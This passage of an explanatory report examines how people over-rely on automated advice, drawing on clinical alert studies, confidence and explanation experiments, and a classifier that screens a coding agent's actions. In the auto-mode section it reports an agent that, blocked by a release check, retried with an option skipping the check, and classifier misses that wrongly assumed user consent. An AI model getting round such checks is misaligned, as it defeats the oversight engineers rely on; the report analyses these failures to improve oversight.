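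In the same comparison, physicians accepted an average of 38.7% of advice from pop-ups and 61.6% of advice that arrived in other ways. The other ways mostly involved pharmacists, who received the alert and raised it with the physician. This suggests that who receives an alert may matter more than its colour. But the second figure comes from only seven studies, and pharmacists could discard irrelevant alerts first, so physicians saw a better selection of advice. Acceptance rates also depend on how researchers count. In one study, the rate was 18% based on the buttons physicians clicked and 47% based on what they later changed. The higher figure includes changes they would have made without an alert.

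A hospital group in Rochester, New York, improved its alerts about possible COVID mainly by changing when they appeared. According to *Addressing Alert Fatigue by Replacing a Burdensome Interruptive Alert*, staff received 8,206 of these alerts a week. The alert prompted them to order infection precautions when they opened a patient's record, often before they were ready to order anything. The group first added a button for people who were not treating the patient, but the number of alerts rose. It then required two symptoms instead of one to trigger the alert. This reduced the interruptions, but the share of symptomatic inpatients with the right precautions fell from 23% to 14%.

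Finally, the group removed the alert from its emergency departments and wards. When a physician there ordered a COVID test and marked the patient as symptomatic, the software now added the precautions to the same order. The share with the right precautions rose to 61%, and alerts fell by more than 80%. This was a before-and-after study during a changing pandemic, so other causes may have contributed.

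The new version interrupted nobody. Unlike Vanderbilt's side panel, it appeared at the moment of decision, and a physician who did nothing got the recommended order. Such a default helps when the recommendation is nearly always right, but an inattentive user will also accept a wrong one, so a default can cause commission errors as readily as it prevents omissions. A coding agent that adds a missing test to every change uses the same method at low risk, since an unnecessary test does little damage. An agent that added a database migration by default would be much more dangerous.

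### Letting routine agent actions through

Pharmacists who screen alerts spare the physician most of the irrelevant ones. An AI classifier does a similar job for the engineer in Claude Code's auto mode. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* (March 2026) explains how the classifier sorts the agent's actions.

Actions that cannot change anything, such as reading and searching files, go ahead at once. So do edits to files inside the project, because the engineer can review them later. Most other actions, including most shell commands and any change outside the project folder, go to the classifier. It first gives a quick yes or no and leans towards blocking. If the first answer is to block, the classifier checks the action again with step-by-step reasoning, and the second answer decides whether the action goes ahead.

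The classifier reads the user's requests and the agent's actions but not the agent's explanations, so a persuasive but mistaken justification cannot affect its output. Such a justification could sway a colleague who reads the agent's summary before reviewing its code.

Anthropic tested the classifier on 10,000 real actions by agents working for its employees, which gives the false-alarm rate missing from its later experiment with testers. The first stage alone blocked 8.5% of harmless actions, and the two stages together blocked 0.4%. But adding the second stage also meant missing more dangerous actions. In 52 real cases where an agent had gone beyond what the user wanted, the share that the classifier let through rose from 6.6% to 17%.

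The table applies these rates to 10,000 actions, on the invented assumption that 10 of them are dangerous.

| | First stage alone | Both stages |
|---|---|---|
| Harmless actions blocked | 849 | 40 |
| Dangerous actions blocked | 9.3 | 8.3 |
| Share of blocks that are right | 1% | 17% |

The second stage avoids nearly 800 needless blocks for each additional dangerous action it lets through. An engineer who had to answer every block from the first stage would see about 91 false blocks for each block of a dangerous action. The trade is much less attractive if the additional action let through could erase a live database.

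The miss rate is also the less certain of the two figures. With 52 cases, the true rate could be from about 9% to 30%. Anthropic drew the cases from sessions where an employee refused the action or someone flagged it afterwards, so the test excludes dangerous actions that nobody noticed.

When the classifier blocks an action, the agent receives the reason and looks for a safer way to continue. The engineer is called in only after three blocks in a row or 20 in one session. A mistaken block therefore usually just means the agent has to try again, whereas in Philadelphia it delayed a patient's treatment. But a mistaken block can still cause a harmful delay, for example if the classifier blocks the command that would end an outage and customers have to wait.

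Agents, like hospital staff, sometimes try to get around a block. In one incident at Anthropic, a check stopped an agent's software release, and the agent retried with an option that skips the check. Auto mode's rules prohibit this.

In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier recognised the danger but wrongly concluded that the user had agreed to it. For example, a user who asks an agent to clean up a pull request has not necessarily agreed to let it overwrite the code's history. The user could settle this in seconds, but the action runs without asking them. Anthropic tried changing the classifier's instructions, but every fix it found did more harm than good. The company advises against using auto mode in place of careful human review on high-stakes systems, though its own testers seldom stopped a dangerous command.

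### Where developers want an agent to stop

Developers have views about when an agent should wait for them. In *You Shall Not Pass!* (2026), Choudhuri, Bird and colleagues asked developers at Microsoft where they wanted AI to play the biggest role over the next one to three years and what they did not want it to handle. They sorted 1,535 answers from 448 people by the most autonomy each answer allowed.

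In 74% of the answers, the developer wanted at least to approve the AI's work before it took effect. In 10%, the AI could go ahead unless the developer stopped it, and in 16% it could work with almost no human involvement. Developers gave AI the most freedom in testing and security work, where many were happy to hand over routine scans and test writing. But they usually wanted the final say in code review. In design and planning, and in mentoring and other work with people, they typically allowed AI only to make suggestions.

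These preferences depended more on developers' attachment to the work than on the damage an action could do. Developers allowed AI about as much autonomy over infrastructure as over writing code, although a mistake in a live system is usually much harder to undo than a mistake in a file. Developers who identified more with a task were less likely to let AI decide without approval, and those who felt accountable for a task were less willing to let AI produce the work at all. One said of code review that "marking my approval puts my name on it".

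Heavy demands had the opposite effect and made developers more willing to give up approval. But an overloaded engineer is also less able to notice afterwards what an agent did wrong. Developers with more experience of AI tools and those more comfortable with risk also allowed more autonomy. Even so, the kind of work and all the measured traits together explained only about 7% of the variation in the answers, while lasting differences between individuals explained roughly another 42%. Many developers will therefore find any single default too strict or too loose.

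The survey records what people said they wanted at one company that strongly encourages AI, and only 15% of those invited replied. Its questions covered kinds of work, not individual commands. A developer who wants to approve an agent's finished change may not want to approve the forty commands that led to it. Claude Code users reject plans far more often than permission prompts, which is consistent with this.

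A team that set its approval rules purely by preference could require approval for the wrong actions. An engineer who loves writing code might insist on approving every edit, though version control can reverse them, and gladly let an agent handle a tedious server migration that version control can't undo. Auto mode's rules instead depend on what an action could destroy, whom it could affect and whether the user agreed to it.

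## Showing confidence and giving reasons

An engineer who approves an agent's work cannot check all of it carefully. The agent could help by stating how sure it is, so that the engineer knows which advice to check, or by giving reasons, so that each check is quicker or finds more errors. Researchers have tested both ideas with clinicians and, much less often, with programmers.

### When a check is worth its cost

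Suppose an agent recommends a repair. Let *p* be the chance that the advice is right, *d* the chance that a check would find the error if it is wrong, *L* the loss from acting on wrong advice, and *c* the cost of checking. A check then saves (1 − *p*) × *d* × *L* on average, so the engineer should check when

(1 − *p*) × *d* × *L* > *c*

Suppose a wrong repair wastes 10 hours of work, and a 12-minute (0.2-hour) check finds 80% of errors. If the agent states 99% confidence and the engineer believes it, the check seems to save only 0.01 × 0.8 × 10 = 0.08 hours on average, so the engineer skips it. But if advice given with 99% confidence is right only 85% of the time, the check would have saved an average of 0.15 × 0.8 × 10 = 1.2 hours, six times as long as the check takes.

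With these figures, the engineer should check unless the advice is at least 97.5% likely to be right, because 0.2 / (0.8 × 10) = 0.025. Stated confidences of 60% and 95% therefore lead to the same decision. The threshold falls to 75% if a wrong repair wastes one hour and rises to 99.75% if it wastes 100 hours. A team could hardly ever confirm that an agent is 99.75% reliable, since it would need about 1,200 past cases without an error. For actions that could do great damage, engineers should therefore check whatever confidence the agent states, as long as checking is quick.

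An agent is well calibrated if its stated confidence matches how often its advice is right, so about 90% of the advice it labels 90% is right. But calibration alone does not make these labels useful. An agent that is right 85% of the time could label every recommendation 85% and be perfectly calibrated, but the labels would not help the engineer decide which recommendations to check. Confidence also has to be higher for right advice than for wrong advice, and the engineer has to act on the difference.

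The table applies the same costs to 100 recommendations, of which 15 are wrong.

| Agent's labels | What the engineer checks | Hours spent checking | Hours lost to errors | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 99% on everything | Nothing | 0 | 150 | 150 |
| 85% on everything | Everything | 20 | 30 | 50 |
| 99% on 80 (1 wrong), 30% on 20 (14 wrong) | The 20 doubtful ones | 4 | 38 | 42 |

Compared with checking everything, labels that separate good advice from bad save 8 hours, whereas the overconfident labels add 100. When checks are this quick, a team risks far more from a bad confidence display than it can gain from a good one. Good labels save more time when checks take longer. If each check took an hour, the labels in the last row would save 72 hours.

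### Confidence figures shown to clinicians

Before a pharmacy hands over a bottle of pills, a pharmacist checks that the contents match the prescription. In *Effect of Uncertainty-Aware AI Models on Pharmacists’ Reaction Time and Decision-Making* (Lester, Rowell and colleagues, 2025), 30 pharmacists made 100 of these checks from photographs with an AI's advice and 100 without it. Half of the pharmacists saw only whether the AI had found a match on features such as colour and shape. The other half also saw a chart of the probabilities behind its answer. The AI gave the wrong recommendation for 18 of the 100 bottles.

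| AI's recommendation | Right decisions, advice only | Right decisions, advice with probabilities |
|---|---|---|
| Approve a correct bottle | 99.2% | 94.1% |
| Reject a misfilled bottle | 91.8% | 96.1% |
| Approve a misfilled bottle (wrong) | 76.7% | 83.3% |
| Reject a correct bottle (wrong) | 81.2% | 86.2% |
| All bottles | 94.2% | 93.1% |

Without AI, the pharmacists approved 94.6% of correct bottles and rejected 81.2% of misfilled ones. Lester and colleagues conclude that the probabilities protected pharmacists from wrong advice to approve a bottle. But each pharmacist saw only two bottles with such advice, so the 83.3% and 76.7% are 25 and 23 right decisions out of 30. That difference could easily be due to chance.

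The probabilities also made pharmacists reject more of the bottles that the AI had rightly approved (5.9% instead of 0.8%), which is why their overall score was slightly lower. If 15 in every 1,000 bottles were misfilled, these rates would mean about 50 more needless rejections and less than one more misfilled bottle caught. A pharmacy might accept that, since a second look takes seconds and the wrong drug can injure someone. Caution does not explain the whole pattern, because pharmacists who saw the probabilities were also better at overruling the AI when it wrongly rejected a bottle. They also decided faster, but they were about seven years younger on average than the other group.

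In another experiment, 220 American physicians each read eight chest X-rays with simulated AI advice, which was right for six and wrong for two. Each piece of advice came with a confidence figure picked at random between 65% and 94%. The average figure, about 80%, was close to the share of advice that was right, 75%, but higher figures were no more likely to accompany right advice. The physicians reached the correct diagnosis 89% of the time with right advice and 25% with wrong advice. The researchers found no evidence that the confidence figure affected how sure physicians were of their diagnoses or how useful they found the advice. Because the figures were random, the experiment cannot show whether an informative figure would have helped physicians with the wrong advice.

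Rezaeian, Bayrak and Asan (2025), in *Explainability and AI Confidence in Clinical Decision Support Systems*, used a working model that classified breast ultrasound images with 81% accuracy. Their 28 clinicians trusted the model less, agreed with it less and took longer when it showed confidence below 90% than when it showed no confidence score. High confidence had no significant effect on any of these. Slowing down when confidence is low follows the checking rule, but the clinicians may have slowed down because the images were harder, since images that a model classifies with low confidence are often hard for people too.

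Rezaeian and colleagues also conclude that high confidence made clinicians rely on the model too much and reduced their accuracy, but the evidence is weak. They report a drop of 1.5 percentage points with high confidence as statistically significant and a drop of 8.7 points with low confidence as not significant, which is hard to reconcile. Every clinician saw the images without figures first, so practice or tiredness could also have affected the comparison. Rezaeian and colleagues did not report separate results for wrong advice.

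Findings outside medicine differ on how much an AI's confidence influences people. In *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), about 200 people rated their confidence in their decisions on a seven-point scale. Their average rating was about 0.25 points higher when the AI was highly certain than when it was not, but only 0.14 points higher when its advice was right than when it was wrong. Their confidence followed the AI's certainty more closely than its accuracy. In *AI, Take the Wheel* (2026), people answered questions together with an AI. The AI's confidence did not strongly predict whether they switched to its answer, and the effect depended substantially on the quality of the explanation.

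### Explanations when the advice is wrong

In the checking rule, a good explanation lowers *c* by showing the reader where to look, or raises *d* by making errors in the reasoning easier to spot. But an explanation can also lower *d* if it persuades people to look less carefully. Suppose the advice is right 85% of the time, as before, but a convincing argument leads the reader to find only 10% of errors instead of 80%. A check then saves 0.15 hours on average, which is less time than it takes.

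The chest X-ray experiment compared two kinds of explanation. Some physicians saw boxes around the areas that supported the diagnosis, and others saw a typical X-ray of the suggested disease beside the patient's own. When the advice was right, the boxes led to more correct diagnoses (92.8%, against 85.3% with the typical X-ray). When it was wrong, physicians did badly with both, diagnosing correctly 23.6% of the time with the boxes and 26.1% with the typical X-ray. That difference could be due to chance. Physicians who saw boxes spent about four seconds less on the advice and agreed with it sooner, whether it was right or wrong. Every physician saw an explanation, so the experiment does not show whether either kind was better than none.

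In *Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients*, Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues (2023) asked 457 clinicians to judge whether pneumonia, heart failure or chronic lung disease had caused patients' breathing to fail. Each clinician saw predictions from an ordinary model for some patients and from a deliberately biased one for others. About half also saw heat maps, coloured overlays that highlight the parts of the X-ray that influenced the prediction, while the rest saw predictions without explanations.

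| | Change in accuracy without heat maps | Change in accuracy with heat maps |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary model | +2.9 points | +4.4 points |
| Biased model | −11.3 points | −9.1 points |

The changes are relative to the clinicians' accuracy without AI, which was 73.0%. Heat maps made no significant difference with the biased model, but the estimate is uncertain enough that they could have recovered as many as 7 of the 11 lost percentage points or lowered accuracy slightly further.

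The heat maps gave clinicians a fair chance to notice the bias. The University of Michigan's *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations* describes a model that predicted pneumonia for patients aged 80 or over. Its heat map highlighted signs of age outside the lungs, such as low bone density, but some clinicians still diagnosed pneumonia in a patient who did not have it. To use such a map, a clinician has to know that it shows what influenced the model and recognise that bone is irrelevant to pneumonia. An engineer needs similar knowledge to notice that an agent has based its diagnosis on the wrong service's logs.

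Explanations sometimes add little even when the advice is mostly good. *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?*, a 2026 review, includes an experiment in which 35 neurosurgeons read 25 brain scans. Seeing the AI's predictions raised their accuracy from 82.5% to 87.7%. Adding explanations raised it to 88.5%, but that further gain was not statistically significant. In *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026), people scored 49.8% after seeing an AI's answer and 48.8% after also seeing its explanation. They would have scored about 76% by copying the AI every time. Their confidence still rose during the task, so a team should not judge explanations by how sure they make people feel.

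Clinicians' confidence can be just as misleading. In *Pediatric Autism Diagnosis Accuracy and Confidence* (2026), clinicians diagnosed 62.5% of cases correctly when the software suggested the right answer and 40.0% when it suggested a wrong one. They felt somewhat more confident with the software than without it, but their confidence did not track the software's accuracy.

### How a language model presents its diagnosis

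Heat maps show only where a model found its evidence, whereas a language model can write out an argument. *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy* (Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues, 2026) tested whether such written explanations help doctors make correct diagnoses. In the study, 101 American radiologists diagnosed 20 published cases from short descriptions and scans. One group worked alone, and the other three each saw GPT-4's answers in a different format: a diagnosis with little or no explanation, a diagnosis with step-by-step reasoning, or a ranked list of five possible diagnoses with short justifications.

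| | Diagnosis only | Step-by-step reasoning | List of five |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4's own accuracy | 75% | 80% | 65% (first on the list) |
| Radiologists' gain over working alone | 5.0 points | 12.2 points | 2.5 points |
| Radiologists gave GPT-4's diagnosis when it was right | 81–90% | 91–94% | 75–88% |
| Radiologists gave GPT-4's diagnosis when it was wrong | 25–31% | 30% | 63–80% |

The ranges cover cases with sound explanations and cases with faulty ones. For the list, they refer to the first diagnosis. Only the 12.2-point gain was statistically significant.

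Spitzer and colleagues conclude that step-by-step reasoning helped radiologists recognise and correct GPT-4's errors. The comparison with the list supports this, but the comparison with the bare diagnosis does not, because radiologists gave the same wrong diagnosis as GPT-4 about 28% of the time when they saw little or no reasoning and 30% when they saw it step by step. The advantage of reasoning seems to have come from correct advice. When GPT-4 reasoned, it was right more often, and radiologists were more willing to agree with its correct diagnoses.

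The researchers also separately analysed the cases where GPT-4 was right in every format or wrong in every format. On these, radiologists scored 94.0% with reasoning, 95.8% with the list and 89.6% with the bare diagnosis, and reasoning had no significant advantage. Another analysis, which adjusted for GPT-4's errors, still favoured reasoning. The results for wrong advice come from only four to seven cases in each format, so a few unusual cases could have changed them considerably.

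The list did surprisingly badly, given that physicians normally consider several possible diagnoses. GPT-4's first choice was wrong in seven cases, and in three of them the right diagnosis was further down the list. Spitzer and colleagues suggest that five named options look complete, so readers stop considering others. Some radiologists may have reached the same wrong diagnosis as GPT-4 independently. An agent that ranks five possible causes of an outage could have a similar effect on engineers, but nobody seems to have tested this.

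Explanations can still help. *Human-AI Collaboration in Healthcare*, a 2026 review of 57 studies, found 11 that reported trust in line with the AI's ability. Good explanations and signals of certainty were among the contributing factors. One of the 11 varied whether the advice was right and found that clinicians made better decisions with explanations than without. But three of the 11 also found some overreliance or confirmation bias, especially when explanations were very reassuring or time was short.

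### Marking doubtful code

A tool that writes code could mark the parts most likely to be wrong, much as a word processor underlines spelling mistakes. One signal it could use is the probability that a language model already assigns to each token (a word, part of a word or symbol) based on its context, and the tool can easily highlight the improbable ones.

*Generation Probabilities Are Not Enough* (Vasconcelos, Bansal and colleagues, 2023) compared marking the tokens a model gave low probability with marking the tokens programmers were likely to edit. The researchers used faulty code that OpenAI's 2022 Codex model had written for three small tasks. To find the likely edits, they had six programmers correct the code for each task and marked every token that at least four of them had edited. Thirty other programmers then corrected the same code, doing one task with no marks, one with improbable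 tokens marked and one with likely edits marked. They had at most ten minutes per task.

| | No marks | Improbable tokens marked | Likely edits marked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average time | 9.3 minutes | 9.6 minutes | 8.6 minutes |
| Tests passed | 38% | 30% | 50% |
| Characters added | 149 | 122 | 92 |

Marking improbable tokens gave programmers no significant benefit over no marks. Programmers were significantly faster when the tokens likely to be edited were marked than when improbable tokens were marked. Compared with no marks, marking likely edits made them only marginally faster, but they also added less code. The differences in tests passed could be due to chance. Programmers changed or removed about 65% of the tokens marked as likely to be edited, but only 26% of those marked as improbable.

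The signals differ because a token's probability depends largely on how many other ways the code could have been written. A variable can have many good names, so each has a low probability even though none is wrong. A mistake can also have a very high probability. In one task, Codex's code added an unnecessary 0 to the end of every answer. The probability marks fell on correct words such as "class" and "return", while the edit marks fell only on the 0. Programmers want to know what needs changing, and earlier programmers' edits are direct evidence of that.

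No ordinary tool has that evidence, because nobody has corrected its code yet. The experiment therefore tested something close to an ideal signal, and even that did not clearly improve accuracy. Vasconcelos and colleagues suggest training a general model on records of how programmers edit generated code. Errors can remain even when the marks are good. After a programmer deleted the extra 0, the code passed every test but still failed in one rare case the tests did not cover.

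Researchers do not seem to have repeated this experiment with current agents, which would need a different kind of mark. An agent may write dozens of files based on one wrong assumption about what the user wanted, and every line can be correct given that assumption. Listing the agent's main assumptions would probably help a reviewer more than shading individual words.

### A confidence label during an outage

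In *ARGUS*, Senja, Razavi Zadegan and Leitner (2026) tried adding a confidence label to an agent's diagnoses. The agent, also called ARGUS, investigates faults in Kubernetes, a widely used system for running software across many machines. It gathers measurements and logs, then posts a probable cause, the evidence, recommended fixes and a confidence label from "Very Low" to "Very High".

In an early version, the underlying model rated its own confidence, but its ratings varied when it investigated the same fault again. The researchers replaced these ratings with a label set by a fixed rule, based on how many of the agent's data requests succeeded and how many kinds of background material it found, such as records of similar incidents. If every request succeeds and the agent finds at least two kinds of material, the label is "Very High".

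Senja and colleagues deliberately caused ten faults, and the agent named the right cause each time. Reviewers judged eight diagnoses fully correct and two partly correct because they were not specific enough or missed a detail. Under the published rule, seven of the ten diagnoses get "Very High" and three get "High". Both partly correct diagnoses are among the seven, so all three with the lower label were fully correct. Ten cases are far too few to measure calibration, but they give no sign that the label separates better diagnoses from worse ones.

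That is not surprising, because the rule rates the agent's evidence-gathering, not its conclusion. Even an agent that receives all the data it asks for may have asked for the wrong data or misread what it got. The label also does not cover the recommended fixes. In one case rated "Very High", the agent correctly found that a software image did not exist but recommended looking for it in the wrong registry.

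The researchers interviewed six on-call engineers at one company about the diagnoses. Two found the confidence label useful as a sign of gaps in the evidence, and three either ignored it under stress or considered it harmful. One of them feared that stating high confidence too early would "guide the team into the wrong direction". Several suggested that missing evidence should be able to lower the label, but nothing should raise it above what the evidence supports. These are six people's opinions, and the study did not measure whether the label changed what they checked or how often they followed a wrong diagnosis.

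All six engineers used the diagnosis to form their first idea of the cause, and all six questioned the fixes. A single confidence label for both would therefore be too low for the diagnosis or too high for the fixes. One engineer described a real incident in which the agent correctly reported that the system could not fetch an image. The agent did not find out that an automatic clean-up rule had deleted the image, because it had no access to that part of the company's cloud account. Its report did not show that anything was missing. Unlike an overall label, a statement of which systems the agent could not inspect would have given the engineer a specific place to check.

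### When the model does not know

A user cannot learn much from a confident answer if the model answers just as readily when it lacks the relevant knowledge. One way to measure this is to ask the model factual questions, set aside those it answers correctly, and calculate what share of the rest it answered wrongly instead of declining to answer.

That rate is not the share of all answers that are wrong, which also depends on how much the model knows. If a model answers a share *k* of questions correctly and guesses wrongly on a share *g* of the rest, the share of its answers that are wrong is

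*g* × (1 − *k*) / (*k* + *g* × (1 − *k*))

Suppose two models both answer 60% of questions correctly. On the remaining questions, the first gives a wrong guess half the time and the second only 5% of the time, and otherwise they decline to answer. About 25% of the first model's answers are then wrong, compared with about 3% of the second's. An engineer would have good reason to check the first model's answers but could often skip checking the second's when little was at stake. These figures would not apply directly to code or outage diagnoses, where an agent can look things up and run tests.

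*Just how sure are you?* (2026), a study of AI models that answer questions about medical images, proposes showing clinicians a recommendation only when the model's confidence is high enough, for example at least 6 on a scale of 1 to 10. Clinicians would then have fewer suggestions to check, and a larger share of them would be right. But this works only if the model is right more often when its confidence is higher. Clinicians could also take the absence of a recommendation to mean that nothing is wrong, as mammogram readers seem to do with unmarked areas. An agent that withholds a doubtful diagnosis should therefore state that it has not found the cause and list what it examined.

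## Training, warnings and deciding before seeing the advice

Confidence labels and explanations depend on whoever builds the tool. A team can also work on its own habits by training people, warning them, or asking them to form a view before they read the agent's advice.

### Trained physicians and planted errors

In *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, Qazi and colleagues (2025) tested 44 physicians in Pakistan who had completed a 20-hour course on what language models can do, how to prompt them and how to evaluate their output critically. The physicians had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases. For each case, they could consult ChatGPT-4o's recommendation, ordinary reference sources, or both.

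The researchers randomly assigned 22 physicians to receive the model's unaltered recommendations. The other 22 received recommendations with deliberate errors in three of the six cases. Three physicians scored the possible diagnoses, the evidence for and against them, and the proposed next steps without knowing which group an answer came from.

| | Error-free advice | Errors in three of six cases | Adjusted difference |
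|---|---|---|---|
| Diagnostic reasoning score | 84.9% | 73.3% | 14.0 points |
| Correct leading diagnosis | 90.5% | 76.1% | 18.3 points |

These averages probably understate the effect of a single piece of wrong advice, because the advice contained no errors in three of the second group's six cases. If that group did as well as the first group on those three cases, it scored about 28 points lower than the first group on the other three.

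Using the model was optional, but about 70% of the participants used it, according to NEJM Clinician, which summarises research for physicians. Making an agent's advice optional is therefore a weak safeguard if most people choose to read it.

The trial cannot show whether the course reduced the harm from wrong advice, or by how much. As Sánchez points out, every participant had taken it, so there was no untrained group for comparison. The trial also had no group without ChatGPT, so the 14 points combine the harm of wrong advice with the lost benefit of correct advice.

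Measuring the course's effect would require four groups, with trained and untrained physicians each receiving either sound or flawed advice. If flawed advice lowered the trained physicians' scores less than the untrained physicians' scores, the course worked. A company that trains its engineers in stages could make the same comparison using recordings of past outages and some false diagnoses.

A course about AI may also be too narrow. Sánchez describes an experiment in which physicians received the same wrong advice, which they believed came from either an AI system or a human expert. The advice reduced their accuracy by a similar amount in both cases. If people follow wrong advice mainly because they are unsure of the answer, learning how language models fail will help them less than learning more about the problem they are working on.

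### Warnings and practice with failures

A general warning takes almost no effort to give, but there is little clinical evidence that it works. Lyell and colleagues warned the students in their study that the alerts were sometimes wrong, and the students still followed most of the false ones. The study had no unwarned group, so we can't tell whether they would have followed more without the warning.

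*Check the box!* (Kupfer, Prassl and colleagues, 2023) reports a controlled test in which people selected job applicants with the help of an imperfect AI dashboard. Some participants received only general information about the system, some were also told that it could make errors, and others were also told that they were responsible for the decision. People checked more when warned about errors, but not when reminded of their responsibility. Those who checked more also chose more suitable applicants, but this may be because conscientious people do both.

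Responsibility did help in a flight simulator study cited by Kupfer and colleagues, where people were less likely to rely uncritically on automation if they were responsible for their overall performance or the accuracy of their decisions. The findings may differ because someone who expects to answer for a result has more at stake than someone who has only read a sentence about responsibility. In another simulator study, participants who learned about automation bias and were told to verify the system did better than those who only received prompts to verify it. Crews were as susceptible to automation bias as people working alone.

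Accountability for an engineer could mean recording why they accepted or rejected an agent's advice. Sánchez cites the medical ethics writer Daniel Sokol, who recommends that clinicians do this for AI recommendations and give a reason other than the system having made the recommendation. An engineer who agrees with an agent that a release caused an incident could write "memory use began to rise right after the release" in the incident log, rather than "the agent identified the release". Neither Sokol nor Sánchez offers a trial of this proposal.

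In the process-control studies that Kupfer and colleagues summarise, participants practised with an automated system that visibly failed, and afterwards they relied on it less and checked it more. Seeing a failure may work better than reading about one because it gives people an example of what to look for. But relying less on a system helps only if the advice people reject is mostly wrong. Goddard's general practitioners would have scored higher by copying every recommendation, so training that made them more suspicious of all advice could have lowered their scores.

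Ideally, practice would teach people to accept good advice and reject bad advice. *Predictive AI Can Support Human Learning while Preserving Error Diversity* (He, Li and colleagues, 2025) studied medical novices who diagnosed lung cancer from scans. Novices who had trained with the AI later departed from its correct advice 16% of the time, compared with 23% for those who had trained without it. Both groups departed from its wrong advice about equally often (65% and 67%). Training with the AI made novices better at using correct advice but made little difference to how often they followed wrong advice.

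Warnings about a particular case have better clinical support than general ones. *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges* (2026), by the group that ran the Pakistani trial, tested such a warning. Seventy-two physicians with AI training diagnosed six cases with optional advice from ChatGPT-5.1. Both groups' advice contained planted errors in three of the cases. One group also saw the model's accuracy on a benchmark and, for each case, an accuracy rating with a coloured traffic light. The rating averaged assessments by three models from different families. This group scored 7.6 points higher than the other (95% confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9).

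The physicians saw the benchmark figure and the traffic light together, so the trial does not separate their effects, though only the traffic light could have shown them which cases to check. The traffic light may also have worked partly because the errors were planted. The researchers added them to ChatGPT's advice, so the other three models were not especially likely to make the same mistakes. When a model makes its own mistake because a case is unusual or its description is misleading, other models may well go wrong too and produce a green light.

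An engineering team could copy both methods. It could have models from other companies rate the agent's diagnosis and show the engineer where they disagree. It could also keep a file of the agent's past mistakes and have new colleagues work through them, mixed with correct diagnoses so that people don't learn to reject everything. These experiments were on medical diagnosis, simulated flight, process control and the selection of job applicants, so how much engineers would benefit is a guess.

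### Writing down an answer first

Suppose an engineer looks at the measurements from an outage and writes "probably the database connections" before opening the agent's report. The engineer has then examined the evidence without knowing the agent's conclusion, so if the report names another cause, the disagreement is a reason to look again. Someone who reads the report first may search for evidence that fits it, and in a large set of logs will usually find some. However, people who have already committed to an answer may defend it against better advice.

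Fogliato, Chappidi and colleagues (2022), in *Who Goes First?*, found signs of both effects. Nineteen veterinary radiologists checked each of 40 dog X-rays for 33 possible findings, with help from a working AI model. Eleven saw the model's output from the start. The other eight recorded their own findings before seeing it and could then revise them.

| | AI output from the start | Own findings first |
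|---|---|---|
| Reported a finding that the AI had flagged | 71% | 65% |
| Correct when the AI was right | 96% | 94% |
| Correct when the AI was wrong | 62% | 66% |
| Average time per image | About 190 seconds | About 190 seconds |
| Images on which the AI seemed useful | 36% | 17% |

The two rows on correctness cover only findings on which the researchers expected experts to agree. In these rows, judging first costs 2 points when the AI is right and gains 4 when it is wrong. If *w* is the share of advice that is wrong, judging first improves accuracy only when

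4 × *w* > 2 × (1 − *w*), or *w* > 1/3

Both differences are uncertain with so few radiologists, so one third is only a rough illustration. It also gives all errors equal weight. Engineers who would lose far more by following a wrong diagnosis than by rejecting a right one have reason to make their own diagnosis before seeing the agent's, even if the agent is fairly reliable.

The radiologists who judged first changed their answers in only about 5% of the cases where they had disagreed with the AI. Fogliato and colleagues' figures imply that the AI was right in about two thirds of the disagreements that remained. The AI matched the experts' majority view on 94% of findings, these radiologists matched that view on 90%, and the two still disagreed on 11% after any revisions. When the radiologists who judged first had identified a critical finding that the AI had not flagged, they wanted a colleague's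 second opinion 9% of the time, compared with 22% for those who saw the AI's output from the start.

Other clinical experiments are more favourable to deciding first. In *Designing AI-Based Work Processes*, physicians thought aloud while diagnosing. They were most accurate when they received advice after their initial diagnosis and least accurate when they received none. Those who diagnosed first processed the clinical information more thoroughly and were better at telling right advice from wrong. Columbia DBMI's *The Persuasively Misinformed Patient* describes a 2026 study of skin diagnosis with nearly 800 participants, from members of the public to primary care physicians. Participants who saw the AI's suggestion first deferred to it more, even the physicians, who otherwise resisted its errors well.

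Everett, Bunning and colleagues (2026), in *From tool to teammate in a randomized controlled trial*, tested whether it matters if physicians see a language model's opinion before or after giving their own. Seventy American physicians worked through written cases with a version of GPT-4 that compared its analysis with theirs. Physicians who saw the model's opinion first scored 85%. Those who gave their own first scored 75% before seeing the model's and 82% after. The 3-point gap between the groups' final scores could be due to chance. But on the final diagnosis and next steps, the physicians who saw the model's opinion first did significantly better, by 8.9 points.

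Judging first may still protect people from wrong advice. The model alone scored 87%, so the trial had relatively little wrong advice to protect them from. The trial suggests that judging first may be a disadvantage when the adviser is better than the user.

The extra time was modest. Cases took an average of 631 seconds when the model gave its assessment first and 688 when the physician did, a difference that was not statistically significant. After the researchers excluded six participants who had not followed the instructions, the physician-first average rose to 723 seconds, about 15% longer than with the model first. Physicians did not mind the extra step, and about 95% in each group said they would use the tool in their daily work. The veterinary radiologists who judged first, however, gave their tool low marks, especially for speed. The tools may explain the difference, since Everett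 and colleagues' model discussed the physician's reasoning, while the X-ray model mostly gave the radiologists a reason to reopen finished work.

The trial also exposed a flaw in the procedure. Physicians who judged first pasted their answers into the model, which had instructions to analyse the case independently. In a sample of these cases, the model's list contained all three of the physician's diagnoses 48% of the time, compared with 3% when the model had not seen the physician's answers. The model's second opinion often partly repeated the physician's. An engineer should therefore write the suspected cause somewhere the agent cannot read it, then compare it with the agent's report.

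Forming a judgment before seeing the agent's advice suits a root cause or a plan, where one sentence is enough to record a view, but it would be impractical for forty routine commands. Before reading a plan, an engineer could note which parts of the code should change, then look closely at anything else the agent proposes to change. During an outage, the engineer needs to see the measurements before the diagnosis, which is difficult if the agent posts both in the same message. A team could set the agent to hide its conclusion until someone has entered a guess. The experiments here involved clinicians and members of the public and had mixed results, so a team has reason to try the method on old incidents before requiring it in live ones.

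### Skill when the software is off

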